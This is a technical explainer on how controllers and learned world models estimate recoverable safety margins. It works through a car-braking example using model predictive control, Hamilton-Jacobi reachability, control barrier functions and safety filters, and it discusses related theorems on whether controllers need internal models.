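# Internal world models that let AI controllers track operating margins and physical constraints

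## Operating margins, physical limits and the models controllers use

An operating margin is the distance between a physical system's current state and a limit it must not cross. Examples include the distance between a car and the obstacle ahead, the difference between a power line's temperature and the temperature at which it sags too low, and the difference between an aircraft wing's angle and the angle at which it stalls. A controller is the device or program that selects the system's actions. It must keep these margins positive while it performs another task, such as driving the car to its destination. Many controllers do this with an internal model that predicts how the system will respond to each action. Engineers may derive the model from physics or have a computer learn it from data. Researchers usually call a learned model of this kind in an AI system a world model.

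A controller can use a model to estimate how close the system will come to its limit if the controller takes the best available actions from now on. No instrument measures this, and errors in the model carry over to the estimate. Most of the difficulty in the subject comes from those errors.

### Plant, state, action and feedback

Control engineers call the physical system the *plant*, whether it is a chemical works, a robot arm or a car. The *state* of the plant is the set of numbers needed to predict what it will do next under a given action. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) lists position, heading and velocity as typical parts of a mobile robot's state, and acceleration and steering rate as typical *actions*. A *dynamics model* computes the next state from the present state and an action.

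A controller usually has only *observations* of the state, which are the readings from its sensors, and these can omit part of the state. For example, a single camera image shows where a car is but not how fast it is moving.

*Feedback* means that the controller measures the results of its actions and uses them to correct errors. Cruise control works without a map of the hills because when the car slows on a slope, the speedometer registers the drop and the controller adds power. Feedback therefore lets a controller work with limited information about the system it controls. But it can only correct an error after it appears in a measurement, which may be too late near a physical limit.

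A *constraint* is a condition that the state has to satisfy at all times. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small car on a race track as its running example. The car must stay between the track boundaries, keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s, and turn no faster than 60 degrees per second. The states that break any of these conditions form the *failure set*. The car is also physically unable to accelerate or brake at more than 1 m/s², whereas it can break the speed constraint. Margins are hard to compute because the controller has to respect the constraints with actions of limited strength.

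### The current margin and the recoverable margin

Engineers measure the distance to a limit with a margin function *l*, which is zero or positive while the state satisfies the constraint and negative otherwise. The *current margin* is the value of *l* at the present state. For collisions, *l* is usually the distance to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside the obstacle. Derajić subtracts a required clearance from that distance, so the margin reaches zero while the robot is still that far from the obstacle.

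The current margin gives no indication of whether the controller can keep it positive. A car may be several metres from a wall, and so free of any collision at this instant, while no braking or steering that the car is capable of can prevent one. The quantity that settles the matter is the *recoverable margin*, written V. Wang and colleagues define it as

V(x) = max over all possible control plans of [ min over all future times t of l(x(t)) ]

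where x is the present state and x(t) is the state that the dynamics model predicts at time t under the plan. (Strictly the maximum is a supremum, since the best plan may exist only as a limit.) The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Take one plan of action, follow the predicted path, and note the smallest value that *l* reaches along it. Then do the same for every other plan and keep the best of these smallest values. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the same quantity as the minimal margin the system can achieve under optimal behaviour.

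V can never be larger than *l*, because the formula takes its minimum over a period that includes the present moment. If V is negative, every plan ends in failure, according to the model. The states with negative V make up the *unsafe set*, which contains the failure set and a surrounding region where failure hasn't happened yet but is unavoidable. When the failure is a collision, roboticists call the states in this region inevitable collision states. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies the same idea to a different kind of failure, in which a robot arm spills sweets while lifting an open bag. Once the arm has pulled the bottom of the bag up too quickly, slowing down won't prevent the spill, even though no sweets have left the bag yet.

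For a stationary obstacle, the doomed region extends towards an approaching robot by roughly the robot's braking distance. A moving obstacle changes the region's shape because the relative motion then matters. Derajić points out that a robot can already be in trouble while it is still far from something crossing its path. Engineers use methods such as predictive control and reachability analysis to compute V, or to avoid computing it in full.

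### A car in front of a wall

Take a car 30 m from a wall, driving straight at it at 20 m/s (72 km/h). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that it cannot steer and that its brakes act at once. If the car can brake at a constant rate b, it needs v/b seconds to stop, and since its average speed over that time is v/2, it covers a distance of

v²/(2b)

before it stands still. With b = 8 m/s² the car takes 2.5 seconds and 25 m. Its current margin is 30 m, and its recoverable margin is 30 − 25 = 5 m. Derajić works out the same case in general form and arrives at the same expression: for anything approaching the wall, V is the distance minus v²/(2b).

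If the car keeps its speed, both margins shrink by 20 m every second, so the 5 m recoverable margin is gone in a quarter of a second. If the car brakes as hard as it can, the current margin falls from 30 m to 5 m while the recoverable margin stays at 5 m. In this example, any weaker braking reduces the recoverable margin. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at 10 m/s the same car would need only 6.25 m to stop.

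Now suppose that the road is slippery and allows only 6 m/s².

| | Braking at 8 m/s² | Braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the wall | 30 m | 30 m |
| Speed | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Current margin | 30 m | 30 m |
| Braking distance | 25 m | 33.3 m |
| Recoverable margin | 5 m | −3.3 m |
| Outcome of full braking | stops 5 m short | hits the wall at 6.3 m/s |

The car on the slippery road passed its last chance to stop in time 3.3 m back, about a sixth of a second ago, but its sensor readings are the same as they would be on the other road. A controller that assumes b = 8 m/s² when the road allows only 6 m/s² will report a margin of 5 m even though the car can no longer stop in time. A smaller error can also hide the problem, because the real margin is already zero when the road allows 6.67 m/s², which the controller's value overstates by only a fifth.

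The values of 8 and 6 are illustrative, but the claim about the sensors is close to what engineers find on real roads. According to Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, a vehicle can generally observe how much friction is available only at the limits of its tyres' grip. Gentle driving uses a small part of that grip, and the wheel-speed and acceleration signals look much alike whether the remainder is large or small. Some estimators try to infer friction from the slight slip that tyres show under light load, but Ojala notes that this signal is noisy and does not always correspond to friction across different surfaces. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) discusses active methods, which apply extra braking or driving torque to provoke a measurable response. Ojala instead reconstructs friction from recorded drives, using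 only the moments of high slip, with the aim that connected cars could warn one another of slippery stretches, which would give the controller a friction estimate before the wall comes into view.

The controller finds the recoverable margin by subtracting a calculated 25 m from the measured 30 m. The 25 m correction does not depend on the wall's position, and Derajić describes it as a loss of distance that the dynamics alone cause. The margin therefore depends partly on the controller's model of the plant's dynamics, which a better range sensor would not improve.

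Assuming weaker braking than is available makes a controller too cautious. A car that assumes 6 m/s² on a road that allows 8 will start braking 33.3 m from every obstacle when 25 m would be enough, and it will treat some recoverable situations as hopeless. Among pedestrians, such caution can stop a robot entirely. Derajić cites this "freezing robot problem", in which a robot that plans for the worst that everyone around it might do finds no permissible way forward.

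### Kinds of model

The braking formula is an example of the oldest kind of model, *physical equations*. Its parameters have physical meaning, so an engineer can check where the value of b came from and change it.

Engineers often know the form of the equations but not the constants, so they use *equations fitted to data*. Ojala, for example, models a car with standard equations that treat the two wheels on each axle as one, and estimates the friction from sensor recordings.

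A *neural network* can learn the whole dynamics model from examples of states, actions and the states that followed, without anyone specifying the form of the equations. It can capture effects that nobody knows how to write down, but it has no single entry for b that an engineer could inspect.

A *latent world model* also learns the description of the state. An encoder compresses observations such as camera images into a latent state, and a second component predicts how this state will change with each action. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), the controller plans using the latent state and never receives the true state of the plant.

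The definition of V applies to any of these models because it requires only a predicted path and a margin function to evaluate along that path.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliar conditions

No model predicts perfectly, and researchers divide the remaining uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the plant or the measurements. The same car braking twice on the same road will not stop at exactly the same spot, and more test drives will not change that. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data. A controller with no data from this road may be unable to determine whether b is 6 or 8, and the right data would resolve this.

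*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes that the boundary between the two depends on the chosen class of models. If a model doesn't include road wetness, the variation in stopping distances between wet and dry days looks like noise. A model that tracks wetness can predict much of that variation.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves with a small construction that some epistemic uncertainty does not shrink however much data of the usual kind one collects. In the construction, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and data can come from two places, A and B. At A, every outcome is a coin flip unrelated to the hidden bit. At B, the outcome equals the hidden bit. If all the training data come from A, even a million examples leave the prediction for B at fifty-fifty. One example from B is enough to determine it. Young also shows that when a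 small fraction of the data comes from B, the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction.

Braking is similar. A year of gentle driving gives mostly data from A, and a single emergency stop gives an example from B. The comparison is not exact, because light tyre slip carries a little information about friction. Still, a large training set is weak evidence that a model is right about behaviour at the limit if hardly any of the data came from there.

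Data are *out-of-distribution* when they are unlike the data from which the model learned. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, caution that the term has no generally agreed precise definition, and they distinguish several things it covers. Sometimes the inputs change, as when a drone whose vision model learned from daytime pictures flies at night. In other cases the inputs look ordinary but the relation between input and outcome has changed, for example because of a feature the robot does not observe. The slippery road is an example of this second kind. A distance of 30 m and a speed of 20 m/s are familiar readings, so a monitor that only checks for unusual readings would not detect the change.

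### Four ways for a margin to be wrong

A computed margin can be misleading because the model's prediction is wrong, because nobody has recognised how uncertain the prediction is, or because the model omits a variable or a failure mode. These problems overlap in practice but need different remedies.

In the simplest case, a *wrong prediction*, the model contains the right quantities but gets a value wrong, such as b = 8 for a car with worn brakes. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose actuators slowly degrade until its learned dynamics model becomes dangerously inaccurate. The direction of the error matters. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains that an optimistic world model predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, which inflates the estimate of V and delays the intervention until too late.

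With *unrecognised uncertainty*, the prediction may be a reasonable best guess, but the model is too confident in it. Suppose the controller's data are compatible with any braking rate between 5 and 9 m/s². A cautious design would plan for 5, which means a stopping distance of 40 m, and would have begun to brake 10 m earlier. If the model reports 8 with hardly any spread, the controller has no reason to brake earlier. Learned models are prone to this error. Sinha and colleagues note that the confidence scores of classification networks are often high and wrong on out-of-distribution inputs.

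A *missing variable* is harder to repair. If the model has no entry for the road surface, it must use one value of b for all roads, and no single value is right for all of them. More data on distance and speed will improve the estimate of the average braking rate, but the car will still hit the wall on the slippery road. Someone has to notice that the surface matters and find a way to measure or infer it.

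A controller with a *missing failure mode* can fail even when every number is correct. For example, a car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 5 m from a wall, as predicted, but a lorry runs into it from behind. The margin function measured only the distance to the wall, so the controller did not account for the lorry. Designers cannot list every hazard in advance, as Sinha and colleagues say of the obstacles that a delivery drone will meet over a city. Nakamura and colleagues wrote their paper partly because roboticists often equate safety with avoiding collisions, which leaves out spills, breakages and toppling objects. Their method lets a robot learn such failures from labelled images, but they caution that even a perfect solution would offer assurance only with respect to the data used to build the world model and the failure classifier.

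## Does a controller need an internal model?

A household thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It works well without a model of how the room gains or loses heat. PID controllers, which are common throughout industry, compute each correction from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing, without predicting the next state of the system they control. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, a computer learns a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) from trial, error and reward, without building a separate model of the system's dynamics.

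The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) concede in *General agents contain world models* that model-free agents have largely supported his view, since some now generalise across a wide range of tasks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes systems that learn a policy directly, systems that learn a world model, and systems that learn both together.

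Several theorems nevertheless appear to show that good control requires a model. Whether they do depends largely on what counts as a model. An *explicit* model is a dynamics model that exists as a separate component, so an engineer can run it on its own. A model is *implicit* when the controller's behaviour encodes information about the plant but no such component exists. The recoverable margin V requires a predicted path and a margin function, so the question for each theorem is whether the model it guarantees could supply both.

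### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that model-making is compulsory. They write S for the events in the system, R for the regulator's responses and Z for the outcomes, and each pair of an event and a response produces one outcome. They take as fixed how often each event occurs. A regulator is then a rule that gives the probability of each response to each event, and it is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

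H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter. It is zero when the outcome is always the same.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping h from S to R, meaning it has one fixed response to each event. To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not optimal. Every response it uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and all but one are unnecessary.

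Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because h maps the system's events to the regulator's responses. For the car approaching a wall at 20 m/s, h could have just two entries, one to start full braking 30 m from the wall on a dry road and the other to start at 38.3 m on a slippery road. The car stops 5 m short each time, so the entropy is zero. But these two entries aren't enough to predict where the car will be after a second of gentle braking, or to work out when to brake from a different speed.

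Richens and colleagues object that the mapping may even be a constant function, with the same action for every state. For example, applying a parked car's handbrake holds the car in place in any weather. John Wentworth complains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the 1970 paper's title and summary are badly misleading, because people who make a model usually try to reconstruct the system. Conant and Ashby also allow that some optimal regulators are not mappings of this kind and are merely "unnecessarily complex". In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues conclude that the theorem does not establish the 1970 title's claim about "every" good regulator.

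The entropy criterion also has a problem for safety, because it measures only whether outcomes are consistent, not whether they are good. For example, a car that hits the wall at the same speed on every run has an entropy of zero.

Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper also distinguishes two kinds of regulation, which is more relevant to margins. In *error-controlled* regulation, a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat when its blood temperature falls, so the response can't begin until the temperature has already dropped. Ordinarily the cow relies first on *cause-controlled* regulation, in which its skin senses cold air and its body starts to produce heat before the blood cools. The cow's nervous system thus links cold skin now to cold blood later, which amounts to a small prediction. Near a physical limit, the time this saves may decide whether the correction comes soon enough.

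Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that uses a weaker idea of a model. They define a controller as a good regulator if some non-empty set of joint states of controller and environment lies within the acceptable range, and the pair never leaves that set once inside it. Their example is a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. They show that an observer can always interpret such a controller as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently from its sensor readings. However, the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. A thermostat can stay within its safe set without storing any information about the set's limits.

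### The internal model principle

Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, established a more specific result for linear systems. It applies to controllers that remove an error completely, even when the plant's parameters change slightly. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, explains that such a controller must use feedback of the error and contain a model of whatever generates the signals it has to follow or cancel.

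Suppose a car on cruise control climbs a slope that takes 0.5 m/s off its speed every second, ignoring air resistance. A basic controller adds power in proportion to the speed error, say 0.25 m/s² of acceleration for every 1 m/s below the target speed. The car settles at 2 m/s below the target, because only an error of that size produces the 0.5 m/s² needed to offset the slope. Quadrupling the gain reduces the error to 0.5 m/s but can't remove it.

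An *integrator* can bring the error to zero. It accumulates the error over time and adds the total to the power, so the correction grows as long as the car is too slow. It stops growing only when the error is zero, and the integrator then holds its value at 0.5 m/s². Wonham gives the integrator in a PID controller as the familiar example of an internal model.

The reason for calling it a model is that at zero error the feedback has nothing left to correct, while the slope continues to slow the car. The controller has to keep producing the right correction by itself, so its own dynamics must be able to generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance. A constant disturbance w satisfies dw/dt = 0, and so does the integrator's value when the error is zero. If the road instead rises and falls in regular waves, the disturbance is a sine wave, which satisfies

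d²w/dt² = −ω²w

where ω is the frequency of the waves. The controller now needs an internal oscillator with the same ω, and feedback will adjust the oscillator's height and timing. With only an integrator, the speed would keep swinging around its target.

This principle guarantees a model of the disturbance, but calculating a margin also requires the engine's limit. The integrator's 0.5 m/s² measures how much effort the controller is using against the slope. If the engine can supply at most 0.6 m/s², the reserve is 0.1 m/s², but the controller doesn't contain the 0.6 m/s² limit. On a slope that requires 0.7 m/s², the car will slow down while the integrator's demand rises without effect.

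The error also reaches zero only in the long run. The car still slows at the foot of the hill before the integrator catches up, and it could fall below a minimum-speed limit in that time. For nonlinear plants, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that the corresponding theory needs further conditions and may guarantee regulation only locally. The states that matter for a margin may lie outside the region where that guarantee holds.

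### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues use "model" in a sense closer to its ordinary meaning. They define a world model as an approximate table of transition probabilities, where each entry P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They prove that anyone can recover such a table from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent.

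The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent observes the state fully and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. δ bounds the agent's *regret*, its shortfall relative to the best policy, so δ = 0.2 means the agent achieves at least 80% of the best possible success rate.

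The extraction relies on goals that the agent can satisfy in either of two ways. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If a competent robot goes for the engineer, the repair was probably the less promising option. To measure a transition probability p, their algorithm gives the agent a choice about N attempts at the same action in the same state:

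- reach s′ in at most k of the N attempts, or
- reach s′ in more than k of them.

The goal requires a different first action for each option, so the first action shows which option the agent chose. The algorithm raises k until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k". With p = 0.3 and N = 10, the probability of at most two arrivals is 38% and the probability of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore switches at k = 3, and the estimate of p is k/N = 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat too early or too late.

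These N attempts make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, and the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Quadrupling n − 1 halves this bound, and a larger δ increases it. For p = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the bound is 0.05 at a depth of 201. An agent with δ = 0.75 needs a depth of 801 for the same bound.

The theorem excludes *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Such an agent needs to rank its actions by their chance of success, but the ranking doesn't reveal the probabilities. If braking is more likely than coasting to avoid a collision in the next step, braking is the right choice whether its chance of success is 90% or 2%. Richens and colleagues prove that knowing an optimal myopic policy doesn't narrow the possible values of any single transition probability. The theorem also doesn't cover a thermostat, which pursues one goal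 rather than many.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The mean error fell from 0.171, for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and queried at depth 10, to 0.031, for agents trained on 10,000 steps and queried at depth 200. The method worked on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, all the agents planned with an explicit learned model, although the algorithm used only their choices. The experiment therefore supports the extraction method but doesn't show that model-free training produces such a model.

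*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state, provided that δ is below one half. The goals must still refer to the true states, because an agent whose goals refer only to observations can be optimal without encoding the hidden dynamics. This limits what the result implies for the car on the slippery road, whose sensors give the same readings as on a dry one.

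For safety, the most restrictive assumption is that the agent can always reach every state from every other state. It rules out permanent failures such as a wrecked car. The proof depends on this assumption because the agent has to return to the same state and try again N times.

### Rare failures

Suppose someone has extracted a complete table of transition probabilities, each accurate to within 0.05, and the plant has a 0.001 probability of failing at each step. (For the theorem to apply, a restart must be able to clear the failure.) The table's entry for this failure could be anything from 0 to 0.051. A controller would calculate that the plant can run forever if the entry were 0, but that it has a 51% chance of failing within 14 steps if the entry were 0.05. The true probability of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is 63%.

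As a transition's probability p gets smaller, the theorem's error bound shrinks too, but more slowly than p. For a perfect agent at depth 201, the bound is about 0.003 when p = 0.001, or three times p. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the relative error can become very large, and that a capable agent may not need to learn some rare transitions.

This can happen with the algorithm's own goals. If p = 0.001 and N is 692 or less, zero failures is more likely than one or more, so a perfect agent will choose "at most k" for every k, including zero. It would make the same choices if the failure were impossible, so its choices can't distinguish the two cases.

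Training data impose a similar limit. In the experiment, agents with 4,000 steps of experience had a mean error of 0.050 at depth 200. Those steps cover 100 combinations of state and action, or about 40 tries each. An event with a probability of 0.001 has only a 4% chance of occurring in 40 tries.

### What an explicit model adds

Even an exact table of probabilities doesn't specify which states count as failures, so someone still has to provide a margin function and calculate V to get a margin. The theorem proves that the policy contains the information about the dynamics, but Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove the agent uses this information to plan. A policy may have no component that computes or reports a margin.

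The policy's actions are a poor substitute for V because they can be the same whether V is positive or negative. Full braking is the right action both for a car that will stop just short of the wall, where V is positive, and for a car that can only reduce the impact, where V is negative.

With an explicit model, an engineer can calculate the effect of a change directly, for example by lowering the braking rate from 8 to 6 m/s² and recalculating the stopping distance without driving the car. The engineer can also check the model by comparing its predictions with later sensor measurements. The difference is the *prediction residual*, and a growing residual is evidence that the model no longer fits the plant. In some cases, engineers can use verification to prove limits on the error. An explicit model can still be inaccurate, and Richens and colleagues note that the model limits how well a controller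 that plans with it can perform.

An explicit model also lets the designer add limits that were not in the training reward. Suppose the car must now stop at least 2 m from the wall. The designer subtracts 2 m from the margin function and uses the same dynamics model to recalculate V. A policy that learned only to avoid contact would need further training, unless the required clearance was already one of its inputs. Such changes are routine in predictive control because the controller recalculates its plan at every time step from the current model and limits.

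## Computing a safety margin from a known model

Even if the dynamics model is exactly right, the recoverable margin V is hard to compute because its definition compares every possible plan over an unlimited future. Model predictive control reduces the problem by looking for one safe plan from the present state. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes V for all states in advance, one time step at a time. A control barrier function avoids searching while the plant is running by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. The example of the car in front of the wall is simple enough to work through all three methods by hand. The car is 30 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and can brake at up to 8 m/s².

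### Model predictive control

A model predictive controller makes a new plan at every time step. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used such controllers since the 1980s. At each step the controller does the following:

1. It measures the present state x₀.
2. It uses the dynamics model f to predict the states x₁ to x_N that would follow from a sequence of N actions. The period covered by these N steps is the *horizon*.
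3. It searches for the sequence with the lowest cost that keeps all predicted states within the constraints and all actions within the actuators' limits.
4. It applies the first action of that sequence, discards the rest and starts again from a new measurement.

In symbols, the controller chooses the actions a₀ to a_{N−1} that

minimise Σ cost(x_k, a_k), subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, a_k) and l(x_k) ≥ 0

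For the car, the controller could minimize the squared difference between the car's speed and a target speed. It discards most of each plan and replans from the next measurement, which gives it feedback on where the plant really went.

A short horizon can be dangerous even with a perfect model. Suppose the target speed is 20 m/s and the horizon is one second. At 30 m from the wall, the controller predicts that holding its speed will leave the car 10 m clear, so it doesn't brake. It starts braking only when the car is 20 m from the wall, but the car needs 25 m to stop. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at 8.9 m/s, although every plan up to that point satisfied the constraints over its whole horizon.

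The usual remedy is a *terminal safe set*. The controller accepts a plan only if the last predicted state lies in a set where the plant can remain forever without breaking a constraint. A set is *controlled invariant* if some policy can keep the plant inside it. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) explain in *The Safety Filter* that this property removes the need to check infinitely many future steps, which would be impossible. For the car, the simplest terminal set is all states in which it is stopped short of the wall.

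If every plan must end at rest, the controller can, at each new step, follow the remainder of its previous plan and then stand still, which is again a valid plan. So if the model is right and a safe plan exists at the start, one will exist at every later step.

A small terminal set limits performance. With a two-second horizon and plans that must end at rest, the car can never exceed 16 m/s, even on an empty road, because it could not stop within the horizon from a higher speed. The largest possible terminal set contains every state with V ≥ 0, and with that set even a one-step horizon is safe. Weekly and Bayen (2026) point out in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* that reachability analysis can provide this set.

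### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis finds V for every state by relating each state to the ones that can follow it. Nakamura and colleagues use this form of the equation:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

If the controller picks the best action, the smallest margin from now on is the lesser of the current margin and the smallest margin from the next step on. The controller can therefore compare single actions instead of endless plans.

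The equation has more than one solution for V. For a car standing still 5 m from the wall, the best action is to stay there, so the equation reduces to V = min{5, V}, which any number up to 5 satisfies. The computer therefore starts with V = l for all states and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, the result is the largest minimum margin that the plant can achieve over the next k steps. This value never rises from one round to the next, and it converges to the recoverable margin.

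The table gives the results of this calculation for the car at half-second intervals. Negative values show how far past the face of the wall the car would have needed to travel to stop.

| Look-ahead | V at 30 m and 20 m/s, brakes deliver 8 m/s² | V at 30 m and 20 m/s, brakes deliver 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 30 m |
| 0.5 s | 21 m | 20.8 m |
| 1.0 s | 14 m | 13 m |
| 1.5 s | 9 m | 6.8 m |
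| 2.0 s | 6 m | 2 m |
| 2.5 s | 5 m | −1.3 m |
| 3.0 s | 5 m | −3 m |
| 3.5 s and beyond | 5 m | −3.3 m |

The calculation reproduces the 5 m margin for the dry road and the −3.3 m margin for the slippery one. Looking one second ahead, the predicted positions of the two cars differ by only a metre. The calculation must look 2.5 seconds ahead to show that the car on the slippery road cannot stop in time.

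The same computation also produces a policy of choosing the action that leads to the next state with the highest V. This policy keeps the plant out of the failure set when V is positive, and is still the best available option when V is negative. In continuous time, the equation becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

### Why the minimum matters

Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards over time, so high rewards at other times can outweigh a collision. Suppose a computer scores two ten-second plans once a second by their margin, the distance in metres from an obstacle, which is negative inside it. The first plan stays 2 m away throughout and totals 20. The second spends one second 1 m inside the obstacle and nine seconds 10 m away, and totals 89. The plan with the collision has the higher total but a minimum margin of −1, compared with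 2 for the other plan, so ranking by the minimum puts the safe plan first. A large penalty for collisions would also correct the order here, but the designer would have to choose its size, and a long enough run of good scores could still outweigh it.

The minimum must also cover the whole horizon, not just its end. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the *backward reachable set*, the states from which the plant can be in failure at exactly the end of the horizon, from the *backward reachable tube*, the states from which it can fail at any time within the horizon. Safety analysis needs the tube because otherwise a predicted path that passed through an obstacle and out the other side would count as safe.

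Many learning algorithms use a modified equation with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, because it has a single solution and repeated application converges to it. Nakamura and colleagues write it as

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

The modified value is never smaller than the true V, because it mixes in some of the current margin. For the car on the dry road, the true value is 5 m, but with half-second steps, γ = 0.99 gives 5.5 m and γ = 0.9 gives 10 m. For the slippery road, γ = 0.9 gives +4.7 m, so a car that is certain to crash appears to have room to spare. The error disappears as γ approaches 1.

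### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is a margin with a rule about its rate of change. The idea dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo showed that, under mild conditions, a system stays within the set where h ≥ 0 if h is not decreasing anywhere on the boundary. This condition applies only where h = 0, so it gives a controller no warning that the system is approaching the boundary. Some later methods required that h never decrease, which would stop a car from getting any closer to an obstacle.

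Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the condition that engineers now use. In its simplest form it is

dh/dt ≥ −r h

where r is a positive constant chosen by the designer. With r = 1 per second, a margin of 20 m may shrink by up to 20 m/s, a margin of 5 m by up to 5 m/s, and a margin of zero not at all. The margin then decays at worst exponentially and never crosses zero.

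To enforce the condition, a computer solves a small optimisation at each step:

minimise ‖u − u_desired‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −r h

Here u_desired is the action that the driver or the main controller commands, and u is the action that the actuators receive. In many mechanical systems, the action enters the equations of motion linearly. The constraint is then linear in u, and the problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve quickly.

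For the car, take h = d − v²/16, where d is the distance to the wall. This is V for brakes that deliver 8 m/s². If u is the braking rate, differentiating gives

dh/dt = −v (1 − u/8)

so the margin shrinks at the car's full speed when it coasts and stays constant under full braking. With r = 1, the condition becomes u ≥ 8(1 − h/v). At 20 m/s with 5 m of margin left, the car must brake at 6 m/s² or more. If the driver is braking at only 2 m/s², the computer raises this to 6, and if the driver is already braking at 7, it changes nothing.

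The value of r determines how early the corrections begin. At 20 m/s, the computer starts to brake 45 m from the wall if r = 1, but only 30 m from it if r = 4. A larger r leaves the driver in control for longer and makes the braking more abrupt.

Finding a valid h is the hard part. The distance d does not work, because it changes at the rate −v regardless of how hard the car is braking at that instant. Ames and colleagues handle such cases by also placing conditions on higher derivatives. A choice of h can also require more than the actuators can deliver. For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead and τ is a minimum time gap. If the same formula were applied to the wall with τ = 1.25 seconds, h would reach zero at 25 m for a car travelling at 20 m/s. The condition would then require braking at 16 m/s², twice the car's maximum.

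One way to respect actuator limits is to fix a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define h as the smallest value of *l* along the resulting path. For the car this again gives 5 m. If the manoeuvre brakes at only 6 m/s², h is −3.3 m, even though the car could still stop in time by braking harder. The backup manoeuvre is one of the plans compared in computing V, so this h can be smaller than V but never larger.

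V can serve as a barrier function. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses a discrete-time version, which requires V at the next step to be at least a fixed fraction of its present value. Wherever V ≥ 0, some action meets this condition, because the best action leads to a state whose V is no lower than the present one.

### From a margin to a safety filter

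A safety filter sits between the task controller and the plant, and changes an action only to prevent a failure. Hsu and colleagues show that a "perfect" filter exists in principle. It allows every action that keeps the next state within the largest possible safe set and overrides all others. With such a filter, a designer can optimise the task controller without considering safety. The same filter also works for a human driver, a learned policy or a conventional controller.

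The simplest kind of filter, used by Nakamura and colleagues, lets the task policy act while V is positive and hands over to the best-effort policy when it is not. The car would hold 20 m/s until it was 25 m from the wall and then brake as hard as it could. In practice the filter has to switch earlier, because V falls by 20 m every second until the car brakes. A filter that checks V ten times a second could be 2 m late, so it should switch at V = 2 m. The requirements for safe switching in the survey *Physical AI* (2026) include lead time for sensing and switching delays, and rules for returning control that don't make the system switch back and forth.

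Other filters make the smallest correction that keeps the plant safe. The quadratic program for barrier functions does this, and engineers can adapt model predictive control to do the same by replacing its objective with the squared difference between the first planned action and the desired one. If a safe plan can begin with the desired action, the filter passes that action on unchanged. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies this idea to racing cars, which must operate close to their physical limits to be fast. A filtered plant can still wander or oscillate within its constraints. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds conditions that also make the plant settle, and demonstrates them in a driver-assistance scenario.

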